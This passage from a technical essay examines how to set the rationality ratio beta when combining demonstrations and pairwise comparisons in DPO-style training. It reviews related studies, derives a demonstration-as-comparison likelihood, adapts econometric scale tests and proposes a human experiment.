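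Some methods for handling noisy labels do not address the choice of $\beta$. Yuan and colleagues list Dr. DPO, by Wu and colleagues, among methods that reweight examples to limit the effect of label noise or data shifts. Because these weights act outside the logistic function, their success alone would not show whether $\beta$ should be raised or lowered.

Yuan and colleagues' own method, HyPO, treats the reference policy as neutral when it favours the rejected response, which strengthens the push towards the chosen one. Even a reference model already trained on preferences favoured the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. Yuan and colleagues warn that if the label is wrong and the reference rightly disagrees with it, HyPO may amplify the error. This supports regularising towards the reference when labels are bad, provided that the reference is often right where the raters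 are wrong.

### Sweeps of the mixing weight

Yuan and colleagues also tried $\alpha$ values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, using an NLL loss on the chosen responses and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The best value on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 0.03, with a length-adjusted win rate of 26.1%, compared with 24.3% for DPO alone. The unadjusted rate stayed at 21.9%. The share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability rose only from 55.9% to 56.3%.

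They stopped at 0.5 because the weighted NLL loss was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, and they did not want the regulariser to dominate. The initial DPO loss is about 0.69, so the unweighted NLL loss must have been about 1.4. That is plausible as an average per token but far too small for the sum over a typical response, even though they write the formula as a sum.

This ceiling cannot depend on how well the raters chose, because the initial DPO loss is the same whether their judgements were careful or random, and the NLL loss depends on how predictable the chosen text is. Matching the two losses also does not match their gradients. For a 200-token response with $\alpha = 0.5$, the gradient of the weighted NLL loss with respect to the log-probability of the whole response has a magnitude of 0.0025. The initial DPO gradient with respect to the same log-probability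 has a magnitude of 0.05 at $\beta = 0.1$, or 0.005 at $\beta = 0.01$.

These demonstrations are winning responses reused from the preference pairs, so a likelihood would give the NLL loss a weight of zero. The best tested weight, 0.03, is close to that, and its small gain over zero is what we would expect from a mild stabiliser. The gain is so small that the sweep gives little reason to prefer 0.03 to no NLL loss.

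Li and colleagues trained the DPO-type version of AIHF on 208,000 demonstrations and a separate dataset of 61,100 comparisons, with a weight meant to reflect the datasets' relative sizes. As the objective is written, each loss is an average over its own dataset and the NLL is a sum over tokens, so the likelihood-based weight is $208{,}000/61{,}100$, or about 3.4.

The weights they tested were hundreds to tens of thousands of times smaller. Multiplying each weight by the number of comparisons gives the number of demonstrations that the whole dataset counts as:

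| Weight on the demonstrations | Average score on six tests | Demonstrations' effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63.46 | 611 |
| 0.001 | 63.80 | 61 |
| 0.0001 | 64.28 | 6 |

At the best setting, 208,000 demonstrations have the influence of six. Different normalisation would not eliminate the gap between the tuned weight and the likelihood-based weight. If the code averaged the NLL over tokens, the likelihood-based weight would be even larger, about 680 for responses of 200 tokens. If the code summed both losses over their whole datasets, the likelihood-based weight would be one, still 100 times the largest value in the sweep.

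The relative size of the datasets does not explain why 0.0001 was the best of the three weights. It is also hard to interpret the weight as a measure of how careless the demonstrators were, since a lower weight discounts their evidence without changing the assumed $b_D$. DPO alone, which has a weight of zero, averaged 63.2, so if the weight explains the scores, adding the equivalent of six demonstrations raises the score by about a point and adding more lowers it. Variation between training runs could account for much of that pattern.

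In smaller experiments on HH, Li and colleagues combined 10,000 demonstrations with either 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons, and AIHF outperformed sequential training in both cases. If the weight reflects the ratio of demonstrations to comparisons, it should fall from 2 in the first case to 1 in the second. Tuning the weight separately for each case would test this while keeping the demonstrators and raters the same.

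## The cost of a wrong ratio and ways to estimate it

Demonstrations and comparisons measure reward in different units, and the rationality ratio $\beta$ converts one into the other. If the two datasets teach the model about different qualities, a wrong $\beta$ can change which quality the model favors when those qualities conflict.

Suppose reward is the sum of a term for accuracy and a term for courtesy. On some prompts the possible responses differ only in accuracy, and demonstrators write the accurate one 88% of the time, which is a log-odds of 2. Raters compare responses that differ only in courtesy and prefer the courteous one 57% of the time, a log-odds of 0.3. With a uniform reference policy and a plain NLL loss, the policy learns a log-odds of 2 for accuracy and $0.3/\beta$ for courtesy. Now a user asks a question to which the model can give either an accurate, curt answer or a courteous,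 wrong one:

| $\beta$ | Learned log-odds for courtesy | Probability of the accurate, curt answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 85% |

If the true ratio is 0.3, the usual $\beta = 0.1$ produces a model that usually prefers the wrong answer. Changing $\alpha$ wouldn't help, because with plenty of data each dataset determines its own term. Checking for sensitivity to $\alpha$ wouldn't reveal the error either, since that check works only where the two datasets overlap.

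### What a wrong coefficient costs in simulation

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured the harm from assuming the wrong coefficient. In their tests, a robot learns the reward for each of four tile colours on a 10-by-10 grid. Simulated people give it demonstrations (a walk across the grid), comparisons of two walks, and emergency stops, which mark where a walk should have ended. The vector of four rewards has unit length, which fixes the scale of reward and lets each coefficient be interpreted on its own.

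To fit the coefficients, the robot first collects feedback on calibration rewards that both it and the person know. With $r$ known, only $b$ is missing, and the robot picks the value that makes the observed choices most probable:

$$\hat b = \arg\max_b \sum_i \Big[\, b\, r(c_i) - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \exp(b\, r(c)) \Big]$$

The robot fits a separate rationality coefficient for each type of feedback, using four calibration rewards and five pieces of feedback on each. The average error of the fitted coefficients was between 0.05 and 0.06. The robot then infers an unknown reward from five pieces of feedback.

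Ghosal and colleagues compared this method with a default coefficient of one and with an oracle that knew the true value. They measured regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the robot misses. When the simulated people were much noisier than the default assumed, the fitted coefficient gave far lower regret than the default, almost as low as the oracle's. When the default was too low, regret barely rose, although the inferred rewards were further from the true ones. They advise erring towards a low coefficient if no good estimate is available.

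Their theoretical argument for this advice is partly sound. If a person makes a choice that is worse than the best option by $\Delta$, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most $e^{-b\Delta}$. A robot that assumes a large $b$ will therefore reject the true reward after a few mistakes. But they are wrong to claim, in another proposition, that if the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at every assumed value of $b$.

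If two options have features (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the true weights are (0.8, 0.6), a perfect chooser picks the first option, which is better by 0.2. The weights (0.71, −0.71) also have length one, but they make the first option better by 1.41. With a coefficient of one, the probability of choosing it is 80% under these weights and 55% under the true ones. The proof wrongly assumes that if the chosen option maximises the true reward, the true reward must maximise the likelihood of that choice. The case for erring low therefore depends mainly on the simulations.

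The advice to err on the low side doesn't transfer to a ratio, either. In a combined loss, assuming that raters are less reliable relative to demonstrators also means assuming that demonstrators are more reliable relative to raters. A $\beta$ of 0.1 is therefore a cautious assumption about one group and a confident assumption about the other.

### Bias, and which feedback is worth more

People also make systematic errors. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, who cared too much about the most intense moment of a walk, or who were over-optimistic about what would happen next. Fitting the coefficient reduced regret for the first two groups, even though no coefficient describes their behaviour exactly. For demonstrators with both of those biases, regret was 0.37 with the default coefficient, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases.

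For optimistic demonstrators, the best coefficient changed considerably from one reward to another, so a value fitted on one task was a poor guide to the next. A developer who estimated $\beta$ on coding prompts and applied it to requests for personal advice could have the same problem.

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when people are fairly rational, but less informative when people are noisy, even if both tasks have the same rationality coefficient. Demonstrations have the advantage with fairly rational people because the person chooses from everything possible. A noisy person choosing from that many options often picks one that reveals little, while a comparison can limit the choice to two revealing ones.

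For a language model, let $V$ be the variance of reward under the reference policy, and suppose demonstrators and raters share a small coefficient $b$. A demonstration gives $b^2 V$ of information about the scale of the reward, and a comparison between responses whose rewards differ by $d$ gives $b^2 d^2/4$. The comparison is more informative only if $d$ exceeds two standard deviations of the reward. For example, if one response in ten has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, $V$ is 0.09. A comparison between a good response and a bad one gives as much information as 2.8 demonstrations, but a comparison between two random responses gives, on average, only half as much as one demonstration.

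Ghosal and colleagues compared the most informative query of each type, so their result applies to a developer who selects pairs carefully. It gives no reason to prefer comparisons of random samples, which many preference datasets contain.

### Seven people and a grid

The user study had seven participants, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The screen showed the reward for each colour. In demonstrations, participants used the arrow keys to steer a marker that moved six steps a second and kept sliding if they did nothing. Comparisons had no time limit. For each reward function, Ghosal and colleagues fitted the coefficients on the other four and compared the result with a default of one.

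Fitting the coefficients improved what the robot learned from demonstrations ($p = 0.02$) and made no clear difference for comparisons ($p = 0.34$), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request ($p = 0.0001$). These results come from 35 trials, five per person, so the trials are not fully independent. The researchers also made demonstrations hard on purpose. The study shows that coefficients can differ between tasks and that the difference can matter, but we can't infer from it which task is harder for people who write and rate text.

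Several other features of the grid have no counterpart in language. A robot can test 1,000 candidate rewards one by one, whereas a language model's reward covers every possible response. Participants could read the reward off the screen, but no such table exists for essays. A detailed marking scheme might come close, though people would still interpret it differently. Time pressure and slippery controls cause physical mistakes, which a writer can correct before submitting. The simulated demonstrators also had no starting habit, while writers favour familiar phrases whatever their reward.

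### The values that other joint methods use

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives demonstrators their own rationality coefficient. Its method, DemPref, starts with a few demonstrations of a robot task and then uses the person's comparisons of trajectories. The demonstrators' coefficient is 0.02 by default, and the formula for comparisons has no multiplier, so the raters' coefficient is 1. The nominal rationality ratio is therefore 50, compared with 0.1 for a plain NLL loss combined with DPO at its usual setting.

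| Setting | Demonstrators' coefficient | Raters' coefficient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues, default | 0.02 | 1 | 50 |
| Ghosal and colleagues, default assumption | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ghosal and colleagues, simulated people in the main test of active learning | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| Ghosal and colleagues, simulated people in a further test | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two rows describe people whom the researchers invented, and Ghosal and colleagues apply the demonstrators' coefficient to each step of a walk, so their ratios are not strictly comparable with a ratio for whole responses. The ratio of 50 has a different weakness, which comes from how DemPref updates its beliefs on a demonstration. It multiplies by $\exp(0.02\,R)$, where $R$ is the demonstration's reward, without dividing by the sum of that quantity over all possible trajectories. That sum depends on the reward being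 estimated. When it is left out, the 0.02 multiplies the whole log-likelihood term and so acts as a loss weight. The omission also makes a demonstration count as evidence for a feature that every possible trajectory shares.

In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons taught DemPref as much as 30 comparisons alone for a driving task, 35 for a lunar lander and 20 for a robot arm. But for the arm, three demonstrations worked less well than one. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to poorer demonstrations, since the arm is hard to control. If the likelihood had described those demonstrations correctly, more of them should have helped on average. The worse result suggests that 0.02, though already small, gave them too much influence on this task.

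Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, index the coefficient by feedback, and say that it should be equal only for feedback of the same type from the same source. Their method, LEOPARD, treats a demonstration as preferred to the agent's own behaviour. For one demonstration $y_D$ and a set of agent behaviours $y_1, \ldots, y_m$, the likelihood is

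$$\frac{\exp(b_D\, r(y_D))}{\exp(b_D\, r(y_D)) + \sum_{k=1}^m \exp(b_D\, r(y_k))}$$

which replaces the impossible sum over everything the person could have done with a sum over a sample. They report no values for the coefficients. Their simulated raters choose with a coefficient of one, and their demonstrations come from agents trained on the true reward, so the experiments contain no human reliability to measure.

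LEOPARD beat both baselines on all four control tasks when it had demonstrations and comparisons. This mixture scored higher than demonstrations alone on two tasks and lower on the other two, with the total amount of feedback held roughly constant. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz et al., 2025) simulated six types of feedback in ten environments and found that types other than comparisons can also train strong reward models. These results support using varied feedback, but simulated feedback can't show which coefficients suit people.

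### A demonstration as a comparison

LEOPARD's likelihood is more than a convenience, because in one case it is exact. The following derivation is new here. Take a demonstration and one response sampled from the reference policy, and shuffle them. If demonstrators follow $\pi_D \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(b_D\,r)$, the probability that $y$ is the demonstration and $y'$ the sample is

$$\frac{\pi_D(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}{\pi_D(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y') + \pi_D(y')\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sigma\big(b_D\,[r(y) - r(y')]\big)$$

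The normalising constant and the reference probabilities cancel, so a demonstration paired with a reference sample is a Bradley–Terry comparison with the demonstrators' coefficient. In DPO's terms, its loss is $-\log\sigma(\lambda h)$, while the loss for a rater's comparison is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$. This gives developers a valid likelihood for any $\lambda$ without summing over all responses. The self-play version of AIHF uses one $\beta$ for both kinds of pair. With reference samples, this would amount to assuming a ratio of one.

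The result depends on where the samples come from. LEOPARD keeps adding behaviour from an improving agent. Once the agent matches the demonstrators, its responses are indistinguishable from theirs, so either response in a pair is equally likely to be the demonstration, but the formula still gives the better one higher odds.

### Fitting beta by likelihood

Comparisons alone cannot identify $\beta$, but independent demonstrations make this possible by fixing the size of $h$. With $\lambda$ set to one, we can treat $\beta$ as one more parameter and minimise

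$$L(\theta, \beta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N_D} \log \pi_\theta(y_{D,i} \mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{N_C} \log\sigma(\beta h_j)$$

At the best $\beta$, the derivative is zero:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N_C} h_j\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta h_j)\big] = 0$$

$\beta$ rises if raters side with the policy more often than the model predicts and falls if they do so less often. In the earlier two-response example, where the ratio was 0.29, the standard error with 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons would be about 0.05, small enough to rule out both 0.1 and 1.

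Setting $\lambda$ to one fixes a unit and implies nothing about how good the demonstrators are. Developers who want a policy sharper than their demonstrators can choose a smaller $\lambda$ afterwards and multiply the estimated ratio by that value to get $\beta$.

A large network makes $\beta$ harder to estimate. If the network learns to rank every training comparison correctly, the loss keeps falling as $\beta$ grows, so the estimate grows without limit. Developers should therefore fit $\beta$ on comparisons that the policy has not trained on. The simplest way is to train the policy on demonstrations only, freeze it, and then fit only $\beta$ to the raters' choices.

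This shortcut is also biased, because the frozen policy's $h$ contains errors. Suppose the true values of $h$ have variance $V_h$ across pairs, and unrelated errors add variance $V_e$. When $\beta h$ is small, the fitted $\beta$ shrinks by roughly the factor $V_h/(V_h + V_e)$. If half the variation in $h$ is error, raters appear half as reliable as they are. The bias may be worse for long responses, since $h$ adds up small errors over hundreds of tokens. Training two policies on separate halves of the demonstrations partly corrects it, because the covariance between their values of $h$ estimates $V_h$, but errors common to both policies would remain.

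### When the estimate fails

If raters almost never disagree, the data can show that $\beta$ is large but not how large. Suppose all 100 raters prefer response A, and demonstrators' choices imply $h = \log 4$. With 95% confidence, the raters' true rate of agreement is above 97%, which puts $\beta$ above 2.5, but the data set no upper limit. Comparisons marked by a program that checks answers are an extreme case of this problem.

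Reusing chosen responses fails less obviously, because it produces a definite number. In the earlier calculations, $\beta$ came out at 1 or about 2 depending on how the developer collected the pairs, so a precise estimate could reflect the collection method rather than the people.

The third failure occurs when demonstrators and raters want different things. In the earlier example, the two prompts had separate ratios of 0.29 and 0.79. A joint fit with equal amounts of data gives about 0.55, which is wrong for both, and nothing in the estimate shows the error.

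### A test from econometrics

Economists who study travel have dealt with this problem since at least 1990. They have two kinds of data: revealed choices, such as whether a commuter took the train, and stated choices, in which the commuter says what they would do under hypothetical fares and timetables. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990), in *Estimation of Switching Models from Revealed Preferences and Stated Intentions*, assume that both depend on the same preferences but have different amounts of noise. If $\varepsilon$ is the noise in revealed choices and $\nu$ the noise in stated ones, then

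$$\text{Var}(\varepsilon) = \mu^2\,\text{Var}(\nu)$$

They estimate $\mu$ jointly with the preferences. They set the coefficient for revealed choices to one, so the coefficient for stated choices is $\mu$. If demonstrations replace revealed choices and comparisons replace stated ones, $\mu$ becomes the rationality ratio. Their framework also lets each kind of data have its own terms. For instance, a length term in the raters' formula could account for a consistent preference for longer responses.

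*The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (Swait and Louviere, 1993) explains how to test whether two datasets share preferences when their noise levels may differ. The analyst fits each dataset separately, then fits them jointly with shared preferences and a free scale ratio. Twice the difference in log-likelihood measures how much sharing preferences worsens the fit. With $K$ preference parameters, the separate models have $2K$ parameters and the joint model has $K+1$, so the analyst compares the statistic with a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. It makes sense to test whether the scale ratio is one only if this first test does not reject shared preferences.

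For the two prompts above, $K$ is 2 because each prompt has one reward difference, and the 5% threshold is 3.84. With 1,000 choices of each kind per prompt, the statistic is about 37, so the test rejects a shared reward. With 100 of each, it is about 3.7, and the test narrowly fails to detect the disagreement. With a single prompt there are no degrees of freedom, so the test cannot be run. A language model has billions of parameters, so counting them is not useful, but a developer could apply the same idea to a few interpretable features or to categories of prompt.

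### Learning the loss weights instead

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2018) offer what looks like a shortcut in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*. They trained one vision network on several tasks and learned the weights on the losses along with the network. Each task $k$ has a noise level $s_k$, and for classification tasks the total loss is

$$\sum_k \left(\frac{L_k}{s_k^2} + \log s_k\right)$$

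The second term keeps the network from assigning very high noise to every task. Setting the derivative with respect to $s_k$ to zero gives $s_k^2 = 2L_k$, so the learned weight on each loss is $1/(2L_k)$.

In the combined objective, this rule would set $\alpha = L_{\text{DPO}}/L_{\text{NLL}}$. With a DPO loss of 0.69 and an NLL loss of 1.4 per token, $\alpha$ is about 0.5. If we instead sum the NLL loss over 200 tokens, $\alpha$ is about 0.0025. The NLL loss depends largely on how many ways there are to word a good response, so demonstrations of creative writing would get less weight than demonstrations of arithmetic, however careful the writers were.

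The reason is an approximation. Kendall and colleagues first put the noise level inside the choice formula, where a rationality coefficient belongs, by dividing the network's scores by $s^2$. They then replace it with a weight outside the logarithm, which is exact only when $s = 1$. Learning $\beta$ inside the logistic function avoids the approximation.

### Separating preferences from noise in models' choices

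Many demonstrators and raters are now language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and noise together for three language models. The models played three games in which their own earnings could conflict with a partner's earnings, equality or the environment. The paper models each choice with a Boltzmann formula, whose precision parameter is equivalent to a rationality coefficient. Other parameters allow for short-sighted planning, discounting of the future, a habit of repeating the last action, and occasional random choices.

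A model may contribute little to a shared fund because it gives little weight to its partner's interests or because it failed to look ahead. Since either explanation can fit the same behavior, the method returns a joint distribution over preferences and decision parameters, in which greater confidence about one can depend on the value of another. Abels and colleagues fix the unit of reward by requiring the absolute values of the weights on money, equality and the environment to sum to one.

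They also collected ten repetitions of 100 scenarios in each game. Repetition helps to separate noise from preference, because differences between a model's answers to the same question are a direct measure of its variability. Their prior is still weighted towards precise choice. At its median, a model whose choices depend only on its own earnings would take the better of two options about 95% of the time when they differ by one token of money. With little data, this assumption would influence the estimated preferences.

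Their results also give reason to doubt that different kinds of feedback share a reward. In one-off choice tasks, all three models weighted their own and their partner's earnings about equally. In the games, the estimated weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero. Errors in the model of decision-making might account for part of the gap, but a joint fit that assumed one set of preferences would have treated all of it as noise. A developer who collects demonstrations and comparisons from the same language model shouldn't assume that both reflect the same goals.

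### An experiment on people

A direct test would recruit one pool of people and randomly assign each person to write demonstrations or rate responses, which makes the two groups more likely to want the same things. Both groups would work on the same prompts from the same written brief, for example to explain a concept to a first-year student in under 150 words. The raters would compare pairs sampled from the reference policy and never see the demonstrations, so that no judgement enters the data twice. The reference policy must not have been trained on these writers' work.

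The researchers would train a policy on the demonstrations alone, using most of the prompts, and freeze it. On the remaining prompts, two groups of raters would judge the same pairs, one with unlimited time and the other with perhaps ten seconds per pair. The researchers would then fit $\beta$ separately to each group's choices. Because both fits use the same values of $h$, errors in $h$ shrink the two estimates by about the same factor, so their ratio stays roughly correct even if neither estimate is accurate.

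The sample need not be large. If careful raters agree on a typical pair 73% of the time, 2,000 judgements give a standard error of about 5% of $\beta$. If the time limit halves $b_C$, agreement falls to 62% and the error for the hurried group is about 9%. The ratio of the two estimates would be $0.5 \pm 0.05$. Because nobody knows in advance how much a time limit affects $b_C$, researchers should generate a third set of labels from a Bradley–Terry simulation with a known reward and a coefficient that they halve themselves. If the fitted $\beta$ does not halve there, the estimation method is at fault.

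Hurrying the writers provides a second check, because it should move the estimate in the opposite direction. If $b_D$ halves while the raters stay the same, $\beta$ should double. This comparison is less clean, because the researchers would have to train a new policy on the hurried demonstrations, and that policy's errors in $h$ may be larger. They should also fit $\beta$ separately for several categories of prompt and apply Swait and Louviere's test. If the ratios differ by more than sampling error allows, a single $\beta$ can't describe these people.

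Finally, the researchers would train combined models over a grid of $\beta$ values for each group of raters and score them on the same benchmark. This would show whether the $\beta$ that developers would choose by tuning changes with the fitted $\beta$. If the fitted $\beta$ halves for hurried raters while the best-scoring $\beta$ stays at 0.1 or rises, then the raters' reliability can be measured by fitting $\beta$ but not by tuning it.
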